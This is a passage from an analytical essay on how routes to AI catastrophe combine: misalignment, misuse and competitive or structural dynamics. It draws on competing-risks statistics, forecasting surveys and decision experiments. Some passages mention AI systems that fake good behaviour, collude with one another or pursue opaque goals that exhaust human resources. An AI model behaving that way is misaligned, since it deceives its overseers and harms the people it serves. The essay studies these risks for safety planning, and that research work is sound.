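They also doubt that people could use one of these systems to repair another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, so the state gains leverage over them just as it stops needing them. Protections within the structural route may therefore fail to back one another up as layers of defence do, because economic relief makes people more dependent on the state.

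Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because society can drift away from human interests even while each system follows its instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much of the remedy in how society adapts to AI and meets people's basic needs.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, had already told several stories that follow this pattern. In one, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, in what he calls a production web, and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. The story ends the same way in a version where engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another where banks automate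 to keep up with the companies instead of being bypassed by them.

Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter which people or machines perform the steps. For example, if one member of a group walking to a restaurant wanders off, the others keep going and the stray rejoins them. It may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. For the same reason, he suspects that aligning or shutting down individual systems will not be enough. He considers work on individual systems and work on competitive pressure complementary and arguably both necessary, which rules out the additive form but not the product.

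The systems in Critch's stories may not be aligned. Their real objectives are opaque leftovers of training that once produced good business results, which is misalignment on the usual definition. An aligned system running a company would presumably tell the board that the company had stopped serving people. But the board might have ordered the system to stop consulting people, because consultation is slow and rival boards have given it up. The decline would then continue even though the system was obedient. Only cases like this, where the system is obedient, belong to the structural route, and Critch does not separate them from cases of misalignment.

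### Would people let it happen?

A commenter who admired Critch's post objected that it assumes companies always make the most efficient change, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and their customers can revolt.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, extends this objection to gradual disempowerment as a whole. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that worsens the danger and omit feedback that would restrain it, such as organised resistance. He draws on Roland's *War and Technology*, which says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Public opinion about AI is already divided, and Jedlička expects such divisions to produce coalitions and political demands. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives.

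The criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether states, markets and culture would check one another, and they explain why protest might fail once AI runs the police and the army. Neither they nor Jedlička estimates how likely people are to act before then, and the major social conflict he has in mind could itself be dangerous. His argument is a good reason to be less certain that protection against the structural route is weak, but not a reason to think that progress on misalignment or misuse would strengthen it.

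### Aligned advisers and extra time

The best case for partial compensation comes from Kulveit and colleagues themselves. Their remedies include AI delegates that would argue faithfully for people's interests and keep pace with automated competitors, along with better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. A faithful delegate is an aligned one, so the delegates depend on strength against misalignment. Like the loosely worded standards that Shah and colleagues hope for, they would be a helpful spillover from alignment work.

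Neither idea has much support yet. Kulveit and colleagues offer delegates as a direction for research and present no evidence that they would work. Companies and governments would have delegates too, probably better-funded ones. The channels through which voters restrain companies also let companies influence governments, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be good at finding such channels. Giving everyone an aligned delegate might leave the balance of power about the same.

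Safer systems might also give institutions more time to adapt. Whether that helps depends on what else happens during that time. Suppose that each year there is an 8% chance that governments agree on lasting protections for human influence, and a 2% chance that people permanently lose their influence. The probability that the protections come first is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, which is the strength of this part of the structural route.

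If safer systems only delayed everything, the yearly chances of reform and of loss of influence might both halve, to 4% and 1%, and the probability would still be 0.8. Extra time helps only if it slows the loss of influence more than it slows reform. Halving only the 2% yearly chance of loss of influence would raise the probability to about 0.89. Advisers that raised the yearly chance of reform from 8% to 12% would raise it to about 0.86.

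Kulveit and colleagues expect direct limits on AI influence, such as mandatory human oversight and progressive taxes on AI revenue, to be mostly stopgaps. The more money these limits cost, the harder companies will try to get round them, and countries that adopt them alone may end up poorer and weaker than those that don't. Even so, a stopgap lowers the yearly chance of a permanent loss while it lasts, which alignment work cannot be counted on to do.

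### What competition does to the other routes

Critch lists a race to the bottom on safety standards as one of his processes. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its commitments on safeguards for increasingly capable models, may be an example. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

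A race would be expected to produce a promise to pause that binds a company only when it is well ahead of its rivals. But this is one company's policy, and the change does not show that the safeguards on any existing model became weaker.

Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI, he proposed that companies embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed on its own only to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. No company can take the other two steps alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a competitor, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported.

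Good institutions, on the other hand, can limit the damage after a technical safeguard fails, for example by ordering a company to shut a system down. They can therefore add another layer of defense against both misalignment and misuse.

Critch gives some reasons to think such institutions are possible. He points to high-reliability organisations, which sociologists have studied for the routines that keep them operating, and to historical precedents for races to the top on standards. But he also observes that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace than a fast one, and presumably people would also have more chances to shut down a system that has started to cause harm if the harm unfolded slowly.

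Strong institutions can partly make up for weak technical safeguards because they act on the same dangers. Technical safeguards do much less to make up for weak institutions when the danger is that everyone's obedient AI systems are competing too hard.

### Whose mistakes count

A government that wants to ease a race has to know which developers could cause a disaster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model in which the answer affects who should get cheap computing power. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance of all developers. Its safety, *s*, is the odds that it avoids disaster, so the probability that it does is s/(1 + s). Writing X for the computing power it spends on safety and *p* for its performance,

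s = A × X^α ÷ p^t.

A and α (alpha) describe how productive safety spending is. The exponent *t* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The winner collects a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if somebody does. Jensen and colleagues then compute the spending levels at which no developer would want to change its own spending, given what the others spend.

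The risks from competing AI developers can be combined in two ways. If every developer can cause a disaster, their probabilities of avoiding one multiply. If only the winner can, the overall probability of avoiding disaster is the average across developers, weighted by each one's chance of winning. For two developers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and equal chances of winning, the first rule gives 0.54 and the second gives 0.75. The same calculations apply to two routes to catastrophe, using the first rule if each route is tested by a separate danger and the second if a single danger tests one route at random. If the safer developer's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the second rule gives 0.84, while the first still gives 0.54.

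This helps explain why the best policy depends on the rule. Suppose one developer believes safety is hard to achieve and its rival believes it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster and their beliefs differ enough, subsidizing the worried developer always does more for safety than giving the same subsidy to its rival. If every competitor can cause a disaster, subsidizing the worried developer doesn't always do more, probably because the rival can still cause a disaster after losing and may cut more corners as it falls behind.

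The rule also matters when one developer turns computing power into performance more efficiently than the other. If only the winner counts, subsidising the efficient developer is better whenever *t* is above −1, that is, unless better performance makes safety much easier. If every competitor counts, subsidising the efficient developer is better only when *t* is high enough. At low values it is safer to subsidise the less efficient developer, because a wider gap would push that developer to neglect safety.

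Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them, and their model has only one input, computing power. It also combines developers, not routes, so it cannot settle whether alignment makes up for bad institutions. Its lesson that the right rule can depend on structure still applies to routes. The winner-only rule would be closer to the truth if the first company to build very powerful AI could stop its rivals' systems from doing harm, while the product rule would be closer if dangerous models spread widely.

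They also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster as unlikely as one wishes. With no serious rival left, that developer is free to spend its resources on safety. The model leaves out what else the developer might do with its position. Friederich's worry about a near-monopoly applies here, so a subsidy that ended the race could weaken protection against misuse.

### Could safety success speed up the danger?

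Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety measures may do active harm. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her means that she falls from higher. The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur, where a failure means an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
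2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at the first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and ask which premise a defender of AI safety would give up.

Optimists reject the first, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people, rules and devices. Near-perfect safety also requires very fine control, which doing damage does not. Using AI to help safety keep pace with the danger would not be enough either, because the balance between them would fluctuate and one bad stretch could bring disaster.

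Others would limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. This approach faces the same obstacles and may also postpone the failure until AI is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues make an exception for measures that do both, like handles fixed to a rock face, which make a climber less likely to fall and give a falling climber something to grab.

A third group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure, such as the lessons people might learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but it is clearly the right thing to do. They accept this, but reply that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters will happen whatever people do. Even if an AI Armageddon were certain, safety measures might bring it closer,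 because AI that seems safe attracts funding, which speeds up development.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose safety measures raise the chance that no failure ever happens from zero to *e*, but make any failure that does happen *k* times as damaging. They reduce expected damage whenever (1 − *e*) × *k* is less than 1. If failures become 25% worse, *e* has to exceed 0.2. If a failure would have been a global catastrophe anyway and could hardly get worse, *k* is close to 1 and even a small *e* is enough. Cappelen and colleagues concede that a maximum level of damage would limit their argument, but they doubt that the damage from AI has one, since AI might do worse than kill everyone.

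The point about funding holds even when failure is not certain. If investors and customers hold back partly because AI seems unsafe, better alignment will bring in money and intensify the race. Cappelen and colleagues give no estimate of this effect. In the earlier example, where a race happens in 30% of futures, perfect alignment raised the overall chance of survival from 0.56 to 0.60. That gain would disappear if perfect alignment also raised the chance of a race to about 41%.

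## What evidence could show which form is right?

Nobody knows how often a misaligned system, a malicious user and a race between companies would each cause a catastrophe in the same future. The candidate forms differ mainly in the size of the overlap they assume, and there has been no AI catastrophe from which to measure it. Even after a catastrophe, survivors would know that one route had led to it, but not whether another would have done so a few years later.

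### What the first catastrophe hides

Statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. If a man dies of a heart attack at 60, nobody can find out whether he would otherwise have died of cancer at 61 or at 90.

Suppose we could watch the coming century 100 times and record what caused the first catastrophe, if any, in each run. No catastrophe occurs in 54 runs, a misaligned AI system causes the first one in 8, and malicious people cause it in 38. At least three quite different situations would produce these counts.

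| How the two routes relate | Strength against misalignment | Strength against misuse | Overlap for misalignment | Futures saved by removing all misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never ruin the same future | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0% | 8 |
| They are independent | 0.90 | 0.60 | 40% | 6 |
| Misuse would ruin every future that misalignment ruins | 0.92 | 0.54 | 100% | 0 |

In the middle row, both routes would ruin the same four futures, and each comes first in two of them. In the bottom row, misuse would later have ruined all eight futures that misalignment ruined first. A funder with this impossibly good record still could not tell whether work on misalignment saves eight futures or none. The funder could infer from the counts that misalignment would ruin between 8 and 46 futures, so its strength lies between 0.54 and 0.92.

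Knowing the dates would not help either. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered an animal exposed to several causes of death. Each cause has a potential lifetime, the age at which the animal would die if that cause were the only one, and the animal's actual lifetime is the shortest of these. Tsiatis assumed that researchers know exactly what share of animals die of each cause at each age, and proved that for any such record, some set of independent causes would reproduce it perfectly.

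The proof constructs a set of independent causes of death. At every age, each one kills at the rate at which the surviving animals die of the corresponding real cause. Together they generate the original record, whether or not the real causes were independent. A close fit between the data and a model with independent causes is therefore no evidence of independence.

Tsiatis also showed how far wrong the assumption can lead. In his example, the probability that the first potential lifetime exceeds t₁ and the second exceeds t₂ is

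exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂),

where δ (delta) sets how strongly the causes depend on each other. With δ at 0.02, an animal that would last a long time against one cause tends to die sooner of the other. If only the first cause existed, 61% of animals would live past age 5 and 37% past age 10. A researcher who assumes independence sees the death rate from that cause climb with age, as 0.1 + 0.02t, and calculates 47% and 14% instead. The same researcher gets overall survival exactly right. For AI, a forecaster could likewise be right about the total risk and badly wrong about what removing one route would achieve.

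Researchers can get around the theorem when they have more data than the dates and causes of death. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which, for two standard families of model, they can use measured characteristics of the individuals to determine how the risks depend on each other. Roughly, if a characteristic raises the danger from only one cause, and the death rate from a second cause then changes among the survivors, the two causes must be linked. This method requires many deaths and a trustworthy model. There is only one world to observe, so the method could apply only to smaller AI incidents.

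### What people do when one disease recedes

Economists have tested a related idea on human health. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues that governments may significantly underestimate the benefit of a programme against one disease if they count only deaths from that disease.

In their model, each life is a strict weakest link, because a person dies of whichever cause strikes first. If a woman would die of one disease at 30 and of another at 50, preventing the first gains her 20 years, but preventing only the second gains her nothing. People who know this will spend on preventing whichever cause would kill them soonest, until all the causes would kill them at about the same age. If a public programme then delays one cause, the return on preventing the others should rise, and people should respond by taking more care.

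Tetanus vaccination during pregnancy is a good test because it protects the baby after birth but has no direct effect on birth weight. *The Production of Child Health in Kenya* (Mwabu 2008) reports that Dow and colleagues, using household surveys from Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe, found that vaccinating mothers had a strong effect on birth weight. Their explanation is that a mother who expects her baby to survive has more reason to invest in prenatal care, which makes the baby heavier.

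Mwabu found the same association in a 1994 Kenyan survey that recorded birth weights for 4,038 children. A referee objected that the model is contradictory, since Mwabu claims that vaccination does nothing for birth weight and then estimates a positive effect. Mwabu replies that the estimate reflects the extra care that vaccination encourages, and that it would fall to zero if the data measured all of that care. The reply is coherent, but his data could not test it. Mothers who seek vaccination may also be those who would have sought other care anyway. Dow and colleagues observed the same mothers repeatedly, which helps account for lasting differences between them, but a new clinic that offered both vaccination and nutritional advice could still produce the pattern.

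Rossi and Villar tested the prediction on a different disease, malaria, in *Private Health Investments Under Competing Risks*. Senegal introduced large subsidies for anti-malaria products in 2009, and their model predicted that families would then spend more of their own money to fight both malaria and other diseases. Their household data fit this prediction, as health spending in malarious regions caught up with spending elsewhere.

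These results count against the additive form for diseases, under which the return on fighting one disease does not depend on the others. They do not separate the weakest-link form from the product form, because under both, progress against one disease makes the others more worth fighting. They also concern a person's incentives and do not measure how often people who die of tetanus would otherwise have died of something else.

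Whether a weakest link in each life implies a weakest link on average is a separate question, and the answer is no. Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment Under Competing Mortality Risks*, accepts the argument of Dow and colleagues for people who know when each disease would strike, but rejects it for people who don't. Suppose that two independent diseases each carry a constant yearly risk, and that life expectancy would be 90 years with only the first and 60 with only the second. With both, it is

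1/(1/90 + 1/60) = 36 years,

well below the 60 that a strict minimum would give. Improving the first figure from 90 to 100 adds 1.5 years, and improving the second from 60 to 70 adds about 3.4. Work on the milder disease is worth less, but it is far from worthless.

This is the constant-elasticity form with σ = 0.5. Chang shows more generally that σ = 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ describes how steeply each risk rises with age (it is not the exponent in the general formula). A constant risk has ρ = 1, which gives σ = 0.5. As ρ grows, deaths from each disease cluster around a particular age, σ falls towards zero, and the formula approaches the weakest-link minimum. The weakest-link form therefore requires both that one disaster ends everything and that the dates of the disasters are nearly certain, and nobody has such knowledge about AI.

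The value of 0.5 applies when strength means years of expected life. If strength means the probability of surviving a fixed period, the same two independent diseases give the product form, in which σ is 1. A funder who mainly wants to delay an AI catastrophe would therefore see the routes as poorer substitutes than a funder who wants to avoid one this century, even if they agreed on how dangerous each route is.

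Chang also explains when preventing one disease might not lead people to do more to prevent others. Prevention costs money that people could spend on living well, so a family that no longer faces one disease may spend the savings on enjoying life instead of on preventing another. Similarly, a government reassured by well-behaved AI systems could spend less on preventing misuse, though this would be a mistake if the two risks multiply.

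### Failure conditions that techniques share

The closest work on AI itself compares defences against misalignment with one another. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start from how the failure probabilities of these defences combine. Ten techniques that each fail independently one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion, but the ten are no better than one if they always fail in the same circumstances.

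To see which case is nearer the truth, Dung and Mai judged whether each of seven conditions threatens each of seven alignment techniques. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capability, systems that learn early on to fake good behaviour, systems that collude with one another, and companies that refuse to pay the extra cost of safety. In their summary table, they marked 27 of the 49 pairs as a threat, 19 as no threat and 3 as unclear.

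The cheap techniques are the most alike. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, share five of the seven failure conditions. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses on paper are also the most expensive. They are iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly splits hard tasks into pieces for AI assistants, and "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Debate and representation engineering are a promising pair because only one condition in the table clearly threatens both, which is that a model may generalise dangerously from its training to new situations.

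Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about each pair and ran no experiments. Some of their judgements are unsettled. For instance, their table lists iterated amplification as free of both deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Techniques that share a failure condition also need not fail together often, because Dung and Mai count any condition that leaves a non-negligible chance of failure.

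All seven techniques belong to the misalignment route, so the finding is evidence about that route's strength, not about how it combines with the others. Some of the conditions could also affect other routes, though. A company that will not pay for costly alignment may not pay for costly protection against misuse either, but a model's tendency to fake good behaviour has no obvious counterpart among terrorists. Researchers could make the same kind of grid for routes instead of techniques to identify possible shared causes, but they would still need to estimate how often each cause occurs.

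In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish several interacting pathways, including autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and they reject any single risk equation for all of them. They note that failures may become correlated if essential institutions come to depend on the same models and infrastructure. They also describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can control, which matters to several pathways.

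A widening gap of that kind would be a shared cause and would push σ below 1. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither side of the gap has an agreed measure, and they deliberately give no calibrated scores or probability of extinction. Their objection to a single equation is strongest against formulas that multiply factors such as capability, autonomy and access within a pathway. Measuring overlap requires no such formula, because it only involves counting the futures that two pathways would both ruin.

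### Asking forecasters for the overlap

Nobody can observe those futures, so the most direct substitute is to ask well-informed people about them. A natural question is how likely a misuse catastrophe would be if misalignment were solved. The overlap affects the answer but is very hard to infer from it.

Let *x* be the probability that misalignment would ruin the future and *y* the probability that misuse would. Let *z* be the probability that misuse would ruin it *given that misalignment would not*. Misuse alone then ruins (1 − x)z of all futures, which leaves y − (1 − x)z for the two routes together, so

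overlap = (y − (1 − x)z) / x.

With *x* at 0.1 and *y* at 0.4, changing *z* by one percentage point moves the overlap by nine points. The table shows what different answers would mean for routes with strengths of 0.9 and 0.6. The last column uses the Clayton formula.

| Overlap: chance of misuse catastrophe where misalignment would also cause one | Chance of misuse catastrophe where misalignment would not | Chance of any catastrophe | σ |
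|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 50% | infinity |
| 20% | 42% | 48% | 2.4 |
| 40% | 40% | 46% | 1 |
| 60% | 38% | 44% | 0.54 |
| 80% | 36% | 42% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 33% | 40% | 0 |

The second column spans only 11 points from the additive form to the weakest link, so someone who rounds answers to the nearest 10% could not distinguish most of these cases. The first column spans 0 to 100. It is therefore much better to ask about the bad futures: "Suppose that misaligned AI would have caused a catastrophe by 2100. How likely is it that misuse would have caused one by then anyway?" Misalignment is the rarer failure, so a forecaster learns more from being told that it would have happened than from being told that it wouldn't.

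The phrase "if misalignment is solved" is also ambiguous. One forecaster may reason that a world able to solve alignment probably has good institutions that also resist misuse. Another may imagine somebody handing the solution to the world as it is, which leaves the chance of misuse at 40% unless the solution itself makes misuse easier or harder. Overlap alone cannot bring *z* below 33%, so a forecaster who answers 25% is either inconsistent or expects alignment work to protect against misuse, which is a spillover.

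A good survey would distinguish the two forms. It would ask for the probability that each route leads to catastrophe, how much the routes overlap, and the chance of misuse both as things stand and if AI were perfectly aligned. It would also define the routes, since careful readers could not tell whether Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence" included misuse.

Averaging experts' answers can give the wrong overlap. Suppose half the experts are pessimists who put the risk at 18% from misalignment and 70% from misuse, while the other half are optimists who say 2% and 10%. Each expert regards the two risks as independent, so the pessimists report an overlap of 70% and the optimists 10%. The average is 40%, which looks like independence for routes with average strengths of 0.9 and 0.6. But a funder who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right should instead average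 the probabilities that both routes fail. These are 12.6% if the pessimists are right and 0.2% if the optimists are, or 6.4% on average. Dividing that by the average misalignment risk of 10% gives an overlap of 64% and a σ of about 0.48.

The extra overlap comes from the funder's uncertainty about how dangerous AI is, which has the same effect as doubt about whether a dangerous capability will arrive. Researchers can't detect this from a survey's average answers, so they need each respondent's full set of answers.

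Nobody can check forecasts about the year 2100 in time to learn who is good at making them. A forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections might have no skill at predicting catastrophes that have never happened.

### Counting smaller incidents

Lesser incidents can supply some of the missing feedback, because researchers can keep observing after they happen. If a model defies its developer's instructions in March, a criminal can still misuse it in May, and investigators can study both incidents. Researchers could classify each incident by route and by cause, such as poor security, commercial pressure or an unexpected jump in ability, and note which kinds of incident occur together.

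Suppose researchers observe several developers for a total of 500 developer-quarters, where a developer-quarter is one developer observed for three months. They find misalignment incidents in 50 of these quarters and misuse incidents in 200. If the two kinds of incident were independent, we would expect both in about 20 quarters. If researchers instead find both in 40, the overlap is 80%, because 40 of the 50 quarters with misalignment incidents also had misuse incidents. If the same overlap held for catastrophes, σ would be about 0.29.

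A link between the two kinds of incident might not carry over to the future. Large developers have more users and more models, so they will tend to have more incidents of both kinds, just as pessimistic experts expect more of both catastrophes. A link that arises this way would be little help in predicting the future, which will contain large and small developers at once. Comparing the same developer in different periods avoids this problem. Detection can also make the link look stronger, because a team investigating one incident is likely to discover others. Repairs can make it look weaker if a developer that has just caught a criminal tightens its monitoring of everything.

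The greatest doubt about using incident counts is whether small failures resemble catastrophic ones. A careless setting can cause a minor incident, but a catastrophe usually requires several safeguards to fail at once. The causes that defeat several safeguards may be the same ones that open more than one route to catastrophe. If so, incident counts would understate how often the routes share a cause.

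Changes in safeguards would be more informative than simple counts. When airports introduced metal detectors, Enders and Sandler examined every kind of terrorist attack, not only hijackings. Similarly, when one developer strengthens its protection against misalignment and others don't, researchers could compare how misuse incidents change at each developer. This would measure spillover from one route to the other, and a safeguard that affects one route first also provides the kind of variation that Heckman and Honoré's approach needs. Forecasters could predict the results beforehand, so that people using their forecasts of catastrophe would at least know who had been right about the incidents.

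## Which form do people and institutions assume in practice?

Until someone measures how much the routes overlap, people who fund safety work or write rules for it have to assume, even if only implicitly, some rule for how protections combine. Psychologists have tested how ordinary people handle this problem. AI companies' safety policies and a public scorecard that grades those companies each contain their own combining rule.

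### Dividing a budget

Elga's exchange with Grilo grew out of experiments with 2,072 participants. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) gave each person an imaginary $100 million to divide among three independent threats to humanity, with the goal of minimizing the chance that any of the three disasters would happen.

For each threat *i*, participants knew the chance of surviving it without further spending, sᵢ, and how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went to it, aᵢ. If vᵢ is the share of the budget that goes to threat *i*, overall survival is

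S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃).

This is the product form with a price attached, since aᵢ measures how well a threat responds to money. Differentiating gives the value of a little more spending on threat *i*:

∂S/∂vᵢ = S / (sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ).

S is the same for every threat, so the next dollar does the most good where sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ is smallest. Elga and colleagues call sᵢ/aᵢ the "complacency" that a threat deserves. The best plan starts with the threat that has the lowest sᵢ/aᵢ. Spending there raises sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ until it equals the next threat's. The two then get equal shares of the spending until their sums reach the third's.

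The rule explains why, in Elga's example, raising a 4% chance of survival to 9% is better than raising a 40% chance to 80%. If either improvement would take the whole budget, the ratios of current chance to percentage points gained are 4/5 = 0.8 and 40/40 = 1. The first threat has the lower ratio, so it has priority, even though the money buys only an eighth as many percentage points there. Because the chances are multiplied together, the better improvement is the one that raises its chance by the larger factor, here 2.25 rather than 2.

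A funder who can split the money does better still by spending the first fifth of the budget on the deadlier threat, which makes the two equally deadly, and then dividing the rest evenly between them. Overall survival is then 3.92%, compared with 3.6% if the deadlier threat gets everything.

In the first experiment, 783 American adults each worked through six problems of this kind. They mostly gave more to threats that responded well to spending, as they should. But they gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive, and they spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured the spread by its entropy, which is 0 when one threat gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get equal shares. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, while the participants' averaged 1.03.

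The researchers seem to have calculated entropy in that comparison from the average allocation in each problem, and this average can look even when nobody split evenly, for example if each person backed a different threat. They also picked problems whose best answers covered the whole range from lopsided to equal divisions, and people would look less biased on problems where a near-even split is right. An uneven division isn't always much better than an even one. In the two-threat example, an even split gives 3.90%, almost the same as the best plan.

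The finding about low survival chances is more robust. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model in which people weigh a threat's survival chance and its responsiveness separately, without taking their ratio. People put a weight of 2.39 on responsiveness, not far below the 2.98 that best reproduces the ideal allocations, but a weight of 0.97 on survival, instead of 3.63. Random differences between people would shrink both weights, but would not explain why the weight on responsiveness shrank by a fifth and the weight on survival by almost three quarters.

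Participants did no better when they didn't have to do the division themselves. In a second experiment, some people also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance, which ranks the threats in the same order as the ratio. Their allocations closely resembled those in the first experiment, and the ideal allocations predicted them less well (a correlation of 0.52, down from 0.74). The factor may have confused people, because 59% of that group failed a question that checked whether they were following, compared with about a third in the other groups.

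The researchers also report no difference between the average allocations under different presentations, but their test could not have found one, because three shares of a budget always average a third, however people divide the money.

No single form from economics fits these results. Someone who thought the threats were additive would spend the whole budget on the most responsive one, and Elga and colleagues confirmed that their participants did not do this. Someone who believed in a strict weakest link would raise the lowest survival chance first, whatever the cost, but the participants gave too little weight to low chances to fit that description. They were closest to people who understand that both responsiveness and the current survival chance matter, but who lean towards the additive answer.

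### Choosing what to fix

Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) found a bias in the opposite direction. In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, they ran nine experiments with 3,653 people. In most of them, a participant won a small cash prize only if two independent events both happened. If one event has a 20% chance and the other a 40% chance, the chance of winning is 8%. Adding 15 percentage points to the first or 30 to the second raises the chance of winning to 14%, so there is no reason to prefer one improvement over the other.

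In the first study, participants could buy such improvements by typing "ab" over and over. They were willing to in 59% of cases when the work improved the less likely event and in 49% when it improved the more likely one, although the two offers were equally good. Lewis and colleagues had expected the reverse because they thought people would be drawn to the bigger number.

In the second study, the improvement to the more likely event was strictly better by one to four percentage points, but people were still 5 to 9 points less likely to work for it. A gap of about 5 points remained in the third study, even though participants were shown how each improvement would change their overall chance of winning. When people in another study had to accept a loss, 59% chose to lower the probability of the more likely event. Among 67 managers who read about a self-driving car project that needed both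 its sensors and its navigation software to succeed, 87% chose to help the part that was further behind.

Lewis and colleagues think that people judge an improvement mostly by what it does for the biggest obstacle, which they call a worst-first heuristic. This is closer to a mild weaker-link form than to a strict weakest link, since hardly anyone who believed in a strict weakest link would have chosen to improve the more likely event. Lewis and colleagues describe the typical preference as favoring 15 points on the 20% event over 34 points on the 40% event. Someone with that preference acts as if σ were below about 0.88.

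The result depends partly on which participants are counted. Lewis and colleagues planned in advance to exclude people who rushed or failed comprehension checks, which removed many participants. They aimed for 600 in the second study and kept 248. The excluded people often leaned slightly towards the more likely event. When they are included, the bias towards the less likely event remains statistically significant in seven of the nine studies, but not in the second or third. The second is the study in which the preference costs people money, so the evidence that the bias is a real mistake comes only from attentive participants.

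### Where the two findings meet

Elga's participants neglected the weakest point, while Lewis's favoured it. The two groups had to decide different things, which explains most of the contradiction.

Elga's participants divided money, so they could hedge by spreading it, and the best amounts for the threats they faced were very different. Lewis's participants mostly took or refused a single improvement, or picked one of two, and the researchers chose the numbers so that the two were tied or nearly so. In the example, the ratios 20/15 and 40/30 are equal, so the best split of a budget under Elga's rule is exactly half and half. A person who always splits evenly would look badly biased in Elga's experiment but would answer a budget version of Lewis's perfectly.

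A preference for balance could produce both patterns. People who try to even out spending would give too little to a threat that deserves most of the budget, and people who try to even out the chances would give too much to the least likely event. Lewis and colleagues think this explanation fits their studies poorly, but they don't rule it out.

Some disagreement remains, though. When applied to Lewis's example, the model that Elga and colleagues fitted to their first experiment predicts that people would give 62% of a budget to the more likely event, but Lewis's participants preferred to improve the less likely one. This is only a rough check, because the model was built for three threats and the example has two. Still, it suggests that the format of a decision can push people to either side of the product form. A funder who splits a yearly budget across misuse, alignment and governance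 faces a decision similar to the one in Elga's experiment, and may underfund the weakest route. A manager who asks what to fix next is closer to Lewis's participants, and may neglect a cheap improvement to a strong route.

As a remedy, Elga and colleagues suggest that advisers show decision-makers several complete allocations, each labelled with the total remaining risk, instead of a list of projects to compare one by one. They didn't test this, but Lewis and colleagues had already tried something similar. In their fourth study, 64% of the people asked which of two events to improve chose the less likely one. Others made a mathematically identical choice between the two lotteries that those improvements would have produced, and they split 50–50.

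Both sets of researchers told participants that the events were independent, so the product form was correct by construction. The experiments therefore tested how well people apply that form when told the events are independent, not whether people expect a misuse catastrophe and a misalignment catastrophe to coincide. Most participants were also members of the public, and Elga and colleagues say the work should be repeated with policymakers before anyone draws strong conclusions about how societies decide.

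### A threshold for every danger

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the companies will do when a model has them. To write them, the companies have to decide whether good protection against one danger can excuse poor protection against another, even though the frameworks contain no formula for overall survival.

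OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* treats each danger separately. In each area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, OpenAI sets capability thresholds and promises not to deploy a model that crosses them until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". The word "associated" ties the safeguards to the danger that triggered them. On this reading, excellent protection against bioweapons does not make up for a model being too good at hacking.

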